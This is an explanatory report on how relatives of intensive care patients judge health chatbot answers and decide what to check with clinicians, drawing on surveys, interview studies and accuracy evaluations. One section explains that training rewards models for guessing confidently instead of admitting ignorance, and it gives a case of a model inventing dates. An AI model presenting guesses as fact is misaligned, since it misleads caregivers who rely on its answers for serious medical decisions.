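# How Family Caregivers Judge Health Chatbots and Decide When to Check with a Clinician

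## Families in intensive care, health chatbots and the meaning of calibrated trust

An intensive care unit (ICU) is the hospital ward for patients with life-threatening illness. Patients there often cannot follow their own treatment, so a family caregiver follows it for them. A family caregiver is a relative or close friend who looks after the patient or keeps up with the care, without pay or medical training. Some of these caregivers now ask a health chatbot what a diagnosis means, why the doctors started a treatment and what to expect next. These chatbots, including ChatGPT, run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on large amounts of text that write answers to questions. Many of the answers are right, but it is hard for caregivers to tell which are wrong and to decide which to take to a doctor or nurse.

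### The relative's position

A patient on a ventilator breathes through a tube in the windpipe and cannot speak. In *Communication difficulties in mechanically ventilated voiceless patients in intensive care units*, Brambilla, Ausili and colleagues (2025) point out that this is true even of patients who are awake, and that more are awake than before because units now sedate lightly or not at all. Relatives therefore depend on the staff for news. Fu, Yao and colleagues (2025) interviewed ICU caregivers before designing a tool for them. In *It Felt Like I Was Left in the Dark*, they describe restricted visits, overloaded clinicians and reports full of specialist terms.

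Doctors' conversations with families in intensive care are short. Fassier, Damon and colleagues (2007), in *One-day quantitative cross-sectional study of family information time*, timed doctors in 90 French ICUs over 24 hours and found that they spent a median of 16 minutes per patient informing the family. Doctors gave 60% of that time to the prognosis, which left roughly three minutes each for the diagnosis and the treatments. Relatives in *Needs of family members of patients in intensive care* (2023) described hurried talks in language they could not follow, and some felt ashamed to ask questions.

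When a patient cannot consent to treatment, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for them. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* (2023) followed 748 ICU surrogates. A third of the patients died in the unit, and before 92% of these deaths the staff had limited life support, which is the kind of decision a surrogate takes part in. About 19% of ICU surrogates have moderate to severe regret long afterwards, according to *Shared Decision-Making With a Surrogate for Life-Sustaining Treatment of Critically Ill Patients* (2026).

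In *Limited family members/staff communication in intensive care units*, Rusinova, Kukal and colleagues (2014) had physicians interview 405 relatives in 22 Czech and Slovak ICUs. About 61% did not understand the diagnosis, the main treatment or the prognosis, and 17% said they had received contradictory information. A smaller Portuguese study, *What we say to families of intensive care unit patients*, found a similar figure of 62%, with 25% of relatives not understanding the diagnosis, 37% the prognosis and 49% the treatment.

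Vick, Berger and colleagues (2024) used a stricter test in *Shared Decision-Making Communication and Prognostic Misunderstanding in the ICU*. Before and after 137 family meetings in US hospitals, they asked surrogates what they thought the doctor believed the patient's chance of surviving a year was, and compared the answer with the doctor's own estimate. Before the meeting, 56.9% of surrogates were off by 20 percentage points or more, and afterwards 42.3% still were. An error of that size can matter to a decision, because earlier work had found that patients are markedly less willing to continue life-sustaining treatment when their chance of survival drops by 20 points.

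Vick and colleagues distinguish this misunderstanding from disagreement. A doctor may put the chance at 20%, while the surrogate thinks the doctor said 50% and believes it is 90%. The first gap, of 30 points, is a failure of communication. The second, of 40 points, may come from hope, religious belief or knowledge of the patient's character, and a clearer explanation may not close it. A chatbot that explains things well is therefore more likely to narrow the first gap than the second.

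*Guidelines on Family-Centered Care for Adult ICUs* (Hwang, Oczkowski and Lewis, 2025) suggests that hospitals hold structured family meetings and offer relatives a place on ward rounds. The guideline panel made no suggestion for or against decision-support tools for families, such as printed or multimedia aids. The 2017 edition had favoured them, based mostly on a single study.

### What a health chatbot does

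Many US adults already use chatbots for health. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Of all adults, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. The reasons closest to an ICU relative's needs were learning more about a doctor's diagnosis (22%), learning about treatments (22%) and understanding lab results (20%). In addition, 18% used them for matters they were uncomfortable talking about, similar to the relatives who were ashamed to ask.

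These figures are self-reported, and the eight reasons do not separate a person's own illness from a relative's. Use falls with age, from 44% among adults under 30 to 32% among those aged 50 to 64 and 17% among those 65 and over. The surrogates in the regret study had a mean age of 56, so the overall figure is probably not far off for families in intensive care, though the survey had no questions about that setting.

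An LLM writes an answer by repeatedly adding words that are likely to follow the text so far. It learns what is likely from its training text, which makes it fluent on almost any subject, but its knowledge is less even. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model trained this way will make some errors even if its training text contains none. These errors involve arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern and so have to be learned one by one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, an LLM is more likely to be right about the purpose of a ventilator, which thousands of texts explain, than about a rare reaction between two drugs.

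Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors, but the incentives work against this. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly therefore earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing and nothing by admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on their preferences rewards the model for sounding sure.

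The result is called a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a reader who saw only one of those replies would have had no sign that it was a guess.

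A general chatbot depends on the user for details about a particular patient. Beyond those, it has only its training and perhaps a web search. If a daughter writes that her father is on noradrenaline, the chatbot can explain that the drug raises blood pressure, but it cannot find out that the doctors halved the dose that morning or that she misheard the drug's name.

Other chatbots draw on the patient's electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's digital file of notes, test results and medications. CareMap, the prototype that Fu and colleagues built for ICU families, does this. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that US users could also connect their medical records to ChatGPT, a consumer product that by the company's count receives health questions from more than 300 million people a week. The records can come from hospitals that use Epic or Oracle Health,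 two widely used record systems, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

The connection is meant for the user's own records, which is a problem for the relative of an unconscious patient. OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* (2026) directs anyone asking about another person to a separate account, or to a separate project with uploaded files. Unless the hospital offers a tool like CareMap, most relatives will therefore type in what they remember or upload what they have.

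A general chatbot may correctly describe the usual course of an illness when this patient's course is unusual, so the caregiver needs to ask a clinician whether the answer fits the patient. A chatbot with access to the patient's record may rely on an entry that is no longer true. OpenAI gives the example of a medication that stays on the list after the patient has stopped taking it, and tells users to check important details against the original source. Here the caregiver needs to ask the clinician whether the record is up to date.

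### Trust, reliance and verification

Much of the vocabulary for how people use a machine's output comes from studies of autopilots and industrial plants. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews that research and first describes cases in which people relied on automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first misuse and the second disuse. For a chatbot, the matching terms are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance, which means rejecting right ones.

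Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. A person forms trust from beliefs about the machine, in a situation where they are uncertain and have something to lose. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. A caregiver may also act on a chatbot's answer she only half believes, because it is two in the morning and there is nobody to ask.

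Reliability is how often a chatbot's answers are correct and complete enough for the purpose. Trust is the user's belief that an answer, or the chatbot in general, is reliable. Lee and See would distinguish this belief from the attitude that rests on it, but the difference matters little when someone is weighing a single answer. Reliance is acting on the answer. Verification is checking it against another source, which for an ICU family normally means a clinician.

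In the Pew survey, 47% of those who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it not too helpful or not helpful at all. These ratings are close to a measure of trust, but they don't measure how many of the answers were right, or how many people acted on them or asked a doctor first.

Lee and See use three ideas to describe when trust is appropriate. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do; trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with differences in the system's capability. Specificity is whether a person's trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the system as a whole. A caregiver whose trust is specific might believe a chatbot's explanation of "sepsis" but doubt its estimate of her father's chances.

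Discrimination, the ability to trust correct answers more than incorrect ones, is resolution applied to single answers. It is hard to acquire in an ICU. According to Lee and See, trust can rest on information about how the system has performed, how it works and what its designers made it for. A plant operator sees how the system performs every day, but a relative may ask a question once and never learn whether the answer was right, because a patient getting worse does not show that the explanation was wrong.

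### One hundred answers

Suppose that over a long ICU stay a caregiver asks a chatbot 100 questions, and 90 of the answers are right. (These numbers are illustrative and don't estimate any product's accuracy.) If she is 90% confident in every answer, her calibration is perfect by the usual statistical standard, because her confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. But she is as confident in the ten wrong answers as in the ninety right ones, so she has no discrimination. Fully calibrated trust would also rise and fall with the reliability of each answer.

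The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong answers a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right answers she rejects. If this caregiver acts on every answer, she accepts all ten wrong answers and rejects none of the right ones, so her over-reliance rate is 100% and her under-reliance rate is 0%.

A second caregiver gets the same 100 answers and doubts 20 of them. Eight of those 20 are wrong, as are two of the 80 she feels sure about. If she is 60% confident in the doubtful group and 97.5% confident in the rest, she is calibrated too, and her average confidence is the same 90%. But her doubts can guide her checking, because asking a clinician about only those 20 answers would catch eight of the ten errors.

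| What the caregiver does | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance | Right answers rejected | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0 of 90 | 0% |
| Rejects 20 at random | 8 of 10 | 80% | 18 of 90 | 20% |
| Rejects the 20 she doubts | 2 of 10 | 20% | 12 of 90 | 13% |
| Rejects all 100 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 90 of 90 | 100% |

However, simply rejecting the doubtful answers is not obviously better than accepting them all. The second caregiver would then make 86 correct judgements, by accepting 78 right answers and rejecting 8 wrong ones, while the first makes 90 by accepting everything. When a chatbot is usually right, a caregiver who rejects every doubtful answer can reject more right answers than wrong ones, even if the doubts are well placed.

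Doubt is more useful when it leads to a check. Suppose a clinician can settle any question correctly. If the second caregiver asks about the 20 answers she doubts, she catches eight errors, keeps the 12 answers that were right, and is left with two errors. The first caregiver has no reason to pick one answer over another. If she checks 20 at random, she will catch two errors on average and be left with eight. She would have to check 80 answers to catch eight errors on average.

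A caregiver can't ask a doctor 80 questions, or even 20, in a 16-minute conversation. If there is time for five, the second caregiver can expect to find two errors by asking about answers she doubts, while the first can expect to find an average of half an error. The ten errors also differ in seriousness. A misread abbreviation may do no harm, while a wrong survival figure can affect a decision about whether to continue life support, so it may be more important to ask about an answer the caregiver is 97.5% sure of than about another she is 60% sure of.

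## What family caregivers say about trusting and checking chatbots

A caregiver who has time to ask a doctor only a few questions must decide which of a chatbot's answers to check. Researchers have rarely watched families of intensive care patients make that decision. They have mostly asked caregivers what they think of chatbots and what they would do with an answer, so most of the evidence is self-reported.

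### The CareMap study

Fu and colleagues recruited 15 people through Twitter, Instagram and Facebook and interviewed each over Zoom for 40 to 60 minutes. All lived in the United States and were recalling a time when a relative aged 65 or over was in intensive care.

Some caregivers had become reluctant to ask questions because of how staff had answered earlier ones. One woman recalled a clinician telling her that she would not understand the explanation. Staff told a man who kept asking about his father that the vital signs were fine and he should relax. Others looked for answers online. One searched Google for the terms in medical reports, and another found that sources conflicted and mostly covered minor matters such as visiting hours. One woman wrote down her questions after each visit and took them to the doctor's office the next day, a habit the researchers built into their prototype.

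CareMap has a timeline and a chatbot, both designed to draw on the patient's electronic health record. The timeline marks the main events of the stay, such as the day the patient went on a ventilator. Caregivers can select a day to see a plain-language summary of the test results, the treatments and what each is for, and the team's goals. They can then compare that day with the one before, which many relatives had struggled to do from scattered conversations.

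The chatbot has three modes. Fact Finder answers direct questions in lay terms. If a caregiver asks why the patient needs a ventilator, it explains that the machine supports oxygen exchange while the lungs recover, and suggests a follow-up question about the signs that the patient can come off the ventilator. Data Interpreter explains what a test result means and what it implies for this patient. When the chatbot lacks the information or the question is too vague, Intention Prompter offers questions the caregiver can ask the clinicians, grouped under current treatment, preparing for the future, and what the family can do.

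CareMap therefore sends caregivers to a clinician mainly with questions it can't answer. A wrong answer in one of the other two modes would not trigger Intention Prompter, because the chatbot would give it as readily as a right one. The caregiver would have to doubt the answer without being prompted. Fu and colleagues recommend that future systems show where their information comes from and help caregivers see when to consult a person.

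Ten of the 15 relatives tried the prototype, with 10 to 15 minutes for each part. Two physicians, one from critical care and one from emergency medicine, reviewed it and rated four AI-written summaries of patient records. Their average scores ranged from 4 out of 5 for accuracy to 5 for specific detail. These scores are encouraging, but two raters and four summaries are too few to establish how often the chatbot would answer a family correctly. The critical care physician said that families who can see the results ask about every number, including ones she doesn't look at. A tool that explains each number might answer some of those questions or prompt more.

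The CareMap prototype used synthetic patient data and had no connection to a hospital's records, and nobody used it for a relative who was in hospital at the time. In *Feasibility of a Large Language Model Chatbot to Support Parental Understanding*, Hunter, Thammasitboon and colleagues (2026) came closer to real use by giving 14 parents in a paediatric ICU a chatbot that drew on their own child's record.

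### A supplement or an authority

Fu and colleagues quote one caregiver on checking the chatbot's answers. P15, a man under 26 whose grandfather had been in intensive care, said he would not "one hundred percent trust the chatbot" and that with time he "might verify" its answers by speaking to a doctor. Other participants talked about convenience. A man whose father had been the patient liked the idea of learning why the team was using a piece of equipment without waiting for a doctor. Another valued the suggested questions because he could get straight to the point with the doctors instead of struggling to think of something to ask.

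Fu and colleagues conclude that caregivers saw the chatbot as a supplementary tool rather than an authority, and felt they needed to confirm its answers with clinicians before making decisions about care. The man who liked the suggested questions fits this conclusion, since he wanted the chatbot's help in talking to doctors. The man who didn't want to wait fits it less well because, at least for that one question, he described the chatbot doing the doctor's job and did not mention checking. A caregiver can also hold both attitudes if her trust is specific in Lee and See's sense.

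P15 would check the chatbot's answers with a doctor, but he also wanted the chatbot to have access to past diagnoses so that a family could know the present one was right. It seems he would use the chatbot to check the doctor as well.

P15's remark about verifying is a tentative intention (he said "might"), and it is the only example of its kind in the paper's list of coded quotations. Fu and colleagues write that "some" caregivers raised such concerns but don't give a number. The interview script partly explains why there is so little evidence on verification. In the prototype sessions, it had four questions for caregivers: how they liked the interface, whether it would be useful, how they would use it and how to improve it. None was about trust or checking, so even if the other nine didn't mention verification, they might still do it. P15's remark may deserve slightly more weight because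 he seems to have made it unprompted. The script for the first round of interviews did include "Would you trust the AI?", but the published results leave out the answers.

The participants were also unusual for relatives of ICU patients. Eleven of the 15 were men, all were under 46, and the patients were mostly their parents and grandparents, with no spouses. The surrogates in the regret study were older on average. Young people who respond to a recruitment post on social media are presumably comfortable online, so they may have been more willing than most families to use a tool like CareMap. The effect on checking is harder to guess, because people who know chatbots well might check less if they feel at ease with them, or more if they have seen them make mistakes.

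A person looking at an invented patient's results can easily say that he would ask a doctor, but he may behave differently when the results are his grandfather's and the doctor has left for the day. Fu and colleagues' reading is therefore a plausible account of what these caregivers thought, but weak evidence of what ICU relatives do with a particular answer.

### Who uses a chatbot for caregiving

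A larger sample comes from the Understanding America Study, an internet panel recruited to represent the US population. In *Prevalence and predictors of artificial intelligence chatbots use for caregiving*, Monin, Angrisani and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 1,300 caregivers in the panel, collected between August and October 2025. The caregivers helped someone with daily activities such as dressing, managing medication or visiting the doctor. About 68% were women and 63% were 50 or older, so they were very different from the CareMap participants. The survey was not specific to intensive care.

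Of the 1,300 caregivers, 487 (37%) had used an AI chatbot, and 121 of those (25%, or about 9% of all the caregivers) had used one for caregiving. The true share may be slightly lower, because the survey let people decide what counted as caregiving, and some included work tasks. Among the 121, 58% had looked for information and 34% for emotional support.

Monin and colleagues then examined which of the 487 chatbot users turned to one for caregiving, adjusting for age, education, income and other characteristics. Each standard deviation of extra internet literacy, scored by familiarity with basic tasks such as email and managing files, was associated with a probability of caregiving use about 7 percentage points lower. Cognitive ability, which the panel measures with number series, vocabulary and verbal analogies, was associated with a probability 6 points lower for the same increase. Caregivers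 who more often felt uncertain in their role were more likely to use a chatbot for caregiving, by about 6 points for each step up a five-step scale. Stress and lack of time made no clear difference.

These differences are sizeable against an average of 25%. The last one is relevant to intensive care, where many relatives don't understand the diagnosis or the treatment. If uncertainty leads people to chatbots, these relatives may be more likely to use them.

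The results on internet literacy and cognitive ability are harder to interpret. Monin and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may be easier to use than medical literature or professional services. They also consider the more worrying possibility that caregivers with weaker skills are less able to recognise a chatbot's limits and rely on it without looking for confirmation, while more skilled caregivers know the risks and avoid it. The survey did not ask whether anyone had checked an answer, and the researchers say they can't tell the explanations apart.

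The analysis also covers only people who already used chatbots, and this selection alone could produce the pattern. People who struggle online may have started using a chatbot for a pressing reason, such as a sick parent, while more practised users may have started for work. The result does not show that less skilled caregivers in general are more likely to ask a chatbot about someone's care.

Survey respondents who had used a chatbot for caregiving could also describe the experience in a few sentences. Of the 128 answers, 48 described the chatbot as useful and 12 named limitations. One person had to keep repeating the same question. Another found the writing sometimes "very sloppy", repetitive and self-contradicting, and a third thought the technology was "not where it needs to be yet". Readers can see these faults on the page, but a fluent wrong answer would not have drawn the same complaints.

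Two other people set limits on their trust. One found the chatbot very helpful while "realizing that it is not always 100% correct", and the other used it for basic questions but would not use it for advice on major medical issues. More than 12 of the 128 caregivers may see limits, since the question asked about their experience in general and most answers were brief.

### The stated reasons

Parents and patients in other studies explained more fully why they would or wouldn't want a clinician's opinion. For *Experiences of Primiparous Mothers Using ChatGPT for Breastfeeding and Infant Care*, Savaş, Tümkaya and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 first-time mothers in Istanbul in late 2025. All had used ChatGPT for questions about their baby, and 12 used it at least a few times a week.

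The 36 UK parents in *Exploring the Acceptance and Opportunities of Using a Specific Generative AI Chatbot* (Lau, Kupiec and Livermore, 2025) had much less experience. Their children had rheumatic diseases, in which the immune system attacks the body. Only 14 had used ChatGPT or a similar tool when they filled in the June 2024 questionnaire, and they mentioned using it for work, general questions and experiments, not for their child's illness. So the UK parents, unlike the mothers, were largely describing what they expected to do rather than what they had done.

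A third group were patients themselves. For *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, Alemdar, Çolak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in Türkiye who had been diagnosed in the previous six months and had asked a chatbot about their diagnosis.

| | Stated reason | Where people gave it |
|---|---|---|
| For checking | The chatbot does not know this patient | Savaş and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues |
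| For checking | Its sources are unclear | Lau and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues |
| For checking | The illness is complex or rare | Lau and colleagues |
| For checking | A mistake could do serious harm | Savaş and colleagues; Monin and colleagues |
| For checking | The doctor is responsible for the decision | Alemdar and colleagues |
| Against checking | Reluctance to bother clinicians | Fu and colleagues; Savaş and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues |
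| Against checking | Clinicians are busy or out of reach | Fu and colleagues; Savaş and colleagues; Lau and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues |
| Against checking | Fear of judgement | Savaş and colleagues |
| Against checking | The problem seems minor | Savaş and colleagues; Alemdar and colleagues |
| Against checking | The chatbot seems well informed | Savaş and colleagues |

### Reasons for checking

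One mother in Istanbul thought ChatGPT gave everyone much the same reply, whereas her doctor's advice would be specific to her baby. Similarly, a woman with breast cancer said her doctor could tell from her face when she was holding something back, while a chatbot could only respond to what she typed. Caregivers interviewed in a Chinese hospital for *Integrating AI-Powered Chatbots Into Patient Education* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found chatbot answers too general. Giving a chatbot access to the patient's record would partly address this objection, but the chatbot still couldn't examine the patient.

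Some of the UK parents were concerned about unclear sources. One parent who tested an early version of the questionnaire would not use ChatGPT because "it doesn't give source references for its reply". Another worried that it drew on unreliable or biased material and that a badly worded question could produce a wrong answer. In *Mapping Caregiver Needs to AI Chatbot Design* (2025), dementia caregivers who tried a prototype chatbot called Carey had similar concerns, and one wanted certified information from a trusted source.

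The UK parents also doubted that a general chatbot could handle questions about their children's illnesses. One parent wrote that juvenile dermatomyositis, which inflames the muscles and skin, was so rare that a chatbot would need special programming for it. The doubt is reasonable, since LLMs are less accurate about rare facts. It also applies to many ICU patients, who may have common illnesses in unusual combinations. The emergency physician who reviewed CareMap noted that most ICU patients are on more than ten medications.

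Most of these parents liked the idea of a specialist chatbot designed by health professionals. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median likelihood of using it for their child's condition was 4, compared with 3 for ChatGPT. Of the 36 parents, 21 preferred the specialist chatbot, 13 rated the two equally and 2 preferred ChatGPT. The specialist chatbot did not exist yet, so the parents had no answers to judge. They based their trust on who would design it, and several expected those designers to keep it accurate. For the same reason, families may trust any chatbot that a hospital offers them, which could lead them to check its answers less.

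Parents may also be more careful with their child's health than with their own. Their median likelihood of using ChatGPT was 4 for their own health and 3 for their child's, although Lau and colleagues report no statistical test of that difference.

For the mothers in Istanbul, the choice between ChatGPT and a clinician depended largely on how serious the problem was. One would ask ChatGPT about sleep or feeding but would call the doctor about a fever. Another, whose baby's allergic reactions had sent the family to the emergency room, wanted an expert's opinion on everything. But a third turned to ChatGPT even after hospital staff warned her that her baby, who had lost weight, might need formula or intensive care. She had it draw up a feeding schedule and found its encouragement calming, and she did not mention showing the schedule to a clinician.

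The reason based on the doctor's responsibility comes from the researchers' summary of interviews with cancer patients, not from a patient's own words. According to that summary, a chatbot can't bear responsibility for a clinical decision. A more accurate chatbot would weaken several of the other reasons but not this one. It could matter a good deal to a surrogate, who may want someone to answer for the advice as well as give it. However, an oncologist conducted the interviews, in some cases with his own patients, which may have encouraged respectful remarks about doctors.

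Many of these are reasons for going to a clinician in the first place, rather than for verifying a chatbot's answers. The mother of the baby with allergies was not checking ChatGPT's answers, because she had largely stopped asking it questions. The UK parents were explaining why they might not use it at all. Verification appears mainly among the cancer patients, who compared the chatbot's answers with what their doctors told them. One woman began to consult the chatbot more after its answers had usually matched her doctor's, though she still trusted the doctor more. A run of matching answers justifies some extra trust, at least for similar questions.

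### Reasons for not checking

People's reasons for not checking with a clinician have more to do with clinicians than with chatbots. Many of the mothers felt unable to contact a physician about things that might seem unnecessary, even though, as first-time mothers, they had questions all the time. One asked who she could keep calling, and said she had no professional support in the first days after leaving hospital. A cancer patient asked a chatbot about headaches and diarrhoea during chemotherapy to avoid repeatedly disturbing her physician. One CareMap participant had likewise not wanted to bother intensive care staff, who were busy with other patients.

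A UK parent wrote that doctors don't have enough time to answer all of a family's questions. The mothers could also use a chatbot at any hour. One used voice messages to ask ChatGPT questions at night, when she could not phone anyone.

Some mothers feared being judged for asking questions. One said people around her sometimes looked at her strangely when she asked something, whereas ChatGPT answered without judgement. Another worried that asking about everything would make her look incapable, and she felt more competent once she could handle simple matters with ChatGPT's help. ICU relatives who are ashamed to ask questions would face the embarrassment they had avoided if they took a chatbot's answer to a doctor.

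Confidence in the chatbot also mattered. One mother believed that ChatGPT had reviewed all the data on the internet and was reporting the combined result. LLMs don't work that way, but someone who believes they do would see little point in getting a second opinion. Another mother trusted ChatGPT more than the people around her, whose experience with babies was from thirty years earlier.

Almost all of these people were explaining why they had turned to a chatbot, and none described getting a doubtful answer and not telling a doctor about it. Still, it seems fair to infer that they would hesitate to raise one, because a caregiver who doesn't want to bother the doctor with a question is unlikely to want to bother him about a chatbot's answer.

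Caregivers who take minor problems to a chatbot and serious ones to a doctor have to know which is which, and some mothers used ChatGPT to find out. One sent it a photograph of her baby's umbilical cord every day and asked whether it looked normal. Another knew to watch for mucus in the stool but not what mucus looked like, so she sent photographs of the stool and felt reassured by the replies. If ChatGPT wrongly tells a mother that all is well, she will keep treating the problem as minor and have no reason to call anyone.

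This kind of false reassurance to a relative is less likely to delay treatment in an ICU than at home, because staff watch the patient around the clock. The greater danger is that the relative goes into a conversation about life support with a wrong idea of the patient's chances and does not think to ask the staff about them.

Unlike most of the others, the mother of the baby with allergies had a doctor who said the family could reach him at any time of day or night. She said that without this she would probably have relied more on tools like ChatGPT. She had both a strong reason to consult a doctor and an easy way to do it, so her case can't show which mattered more. ICU families usually have a strong reason to consult a doctor but lack easy access to one.

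## How reliable the answers are, and how this changes when a layperson asks

To decide how much to trust a chatbot, a caregiver would need to know how often it is right. That depends on the question, the information the chatbot has about the patient, and how well she describes the problem. Chatbots do well in tests where doctors write the questions, but laypeople who asked similar models questions in their own words got much less help from them.

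### A chatbot with the child's record

Two physicians rated CareMap's summaries 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but they read only four summaries. Hunter and colleagues graded far more text, from chatbot conversations with 14 parents of patients at a Houston children's hospital between August and December 2024. For each parent, the lead researcher entered the child's latest progress notes, test and imaging results and medication list into a chatbot running on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. The parent then had ten minutes to use it alone. Parents asked a median of six questions.

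The lead researcher and the clinician who ordered the child's treatment separately graded every sentence the chatbot wrote. They rated an error minor if it was unlikely to cause harm and easy to clarify, moderate if it was likely to cause confusion, and severe if it was likely to harm the patient or parent. Of the 1,225 sentences, 1,217 (99.3%) were accurate. The other eight had minor errors, for example about what a drug was for.

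A parent reads a whole conversation, so her chance of seeing an error is higher than the error rate per sentence. There were eight errors in 1,225 sentences, a rate of 0.65%, and an average of 87.5 sentences per parent. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a conversation of that length is 1 − (1 − 8/1,225)^87.5, or about 44%. The chance would be lower if errors cluster. For example, a chatbot that misidentifies why a child is on a drug may repeat the mistake in several sentences, so fewer parents would see an error, but some would see more than one.

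According to the severity ratings, the 44% is the chance of encountering an error that a nurse could easily correct. The reviewers found no moderate or severe errors, but 14 conversations are too few to show that serious errors are rare. Even if one in five conversations contained a serious error, there would be a 4% chance of seeing none in 14.

The count of eight errors also depended on the judgment of a third physician. The two original reviewers disagreed about 30 sentences, and the third physician ruled that 22 were accurate and eight were errors. For each of the eight, one of the original reviewers had judged the sentence accurate. If all 30 were errors, the rate would be 2.4%, and the chance of at least one error in a conversation would be about 89%. Grading sentence by sentence also misses what the chatbot leaves out. An answer about a ventilator can be accurate in every sentence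 and still fail to mention that the child's lungs are getting worse.

Some conditions favoured the chatbot. A researcher had given it up-to-date records, the parents were comfortable using a laptop, and the attending physicians could exclude families. But GPT-4o is now several generations old, and a newer model with the same records would probably make fewer errors.

### Questions written for the test

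Most relatives don't have a chatbot with access to the patient's record. Three studies put typical questions from ICU families to chatbots without that access. *An evaluation of DeepSeek and healthcare professionals' Q&A capabilities* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 with an ICU clinician. *Can Large Language Models Support Family Communication in the Intensive Care Unit?* (Yildirim, Demiray and colleagues, 2026) compared five chatbots with one another. *AI-Driven Information for Relatives of Patients with Malignant Middle Cerebral Artery Infarction* (Al Barajraji, Barrit and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o with questions about an operation that removes part of the skull to relieve swelling after a massive stroke.

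| Study | Who wrote the questions | Who graded accuracy | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Two ICU clinicians (30 questions) | Two other ICU physicians, together with actors | Median 3.5 out of 5 for DeepSeek, 3.0 for the clinician |
| Yildirim and colleagues | The five chatbots (25 questions) | Two intensive care specialists | Mean 5.66 out of 6 for the highest scorer, Claude Sonnet 4 |
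| Al Barajraji and colleagues | Seven practitioners (25 questions) | An intensive care doctor, a neurologist and two neurosurgeons | Means of 4.3 to 4.4 out of 5 for GPT-4o |

Relatives did not write the questions in any of these studies. Yildirim and colleagues had each of five chatbots list questions that ICU families often ask, then put the combined set to all five. These questions were probably easy for the chatbots, because a chatbot is likely to list questions that its training text covers well and to phrase them clearly. Grok-4 still scored significantly lower than the other four, so the choice of chatbot can matter even for routine questions.

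Li and colleagues found no significant difference between DeepSeek and the clinician in accuracy or safety, but only 15 of DeepSeek's 30 answers and 14 of the clinician's scored 4 or 5 for accuracy. The study used a single clinician, who wrote replies about no particular patient, which is not how doctors normally talk to families. The researchers excluded questions that depended on an individual patient's data and did not try to cover complex discussions such as end-of-life care.

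Li and colleagues also asked 600 relatives of ICU patients to rate the answers without knowing who had written them. Two-thirds were satisfied with DeepSeek's answers and 43% with the clinician's, although the answers differed little in accuracy. The researchers suggest that the relatives may have preferred DeepSeek's answers because they were often longer, better structured and warmer in tone.

The answers in the stroke study were accurate but hard to read, requiring a university education according to standard readability formulas. Al Barajraji and colleagues had only clinicians judge the answers' clarity, and the clinicians rated it highly, though relatives might have found the answers less clear.

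### What laypeople got from the same kind of model

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what people without medical training can do with a chatbot's help. Between August and October 2024, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten written scenarios and imagined being the person described, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they based the choice on.

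Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four others listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from that list.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

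| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

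The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of care, and all of them tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

The second row of the table helps show where correct answers were lost. With the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with a participant, they did so in only about 69%, so in roughly a quarter of cases participants didn't get a relevant condition that the model could have named. Many participants then left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were correct. Picking at random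 from the models' suggestions would have been almost as accurate, so participants were very poor at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

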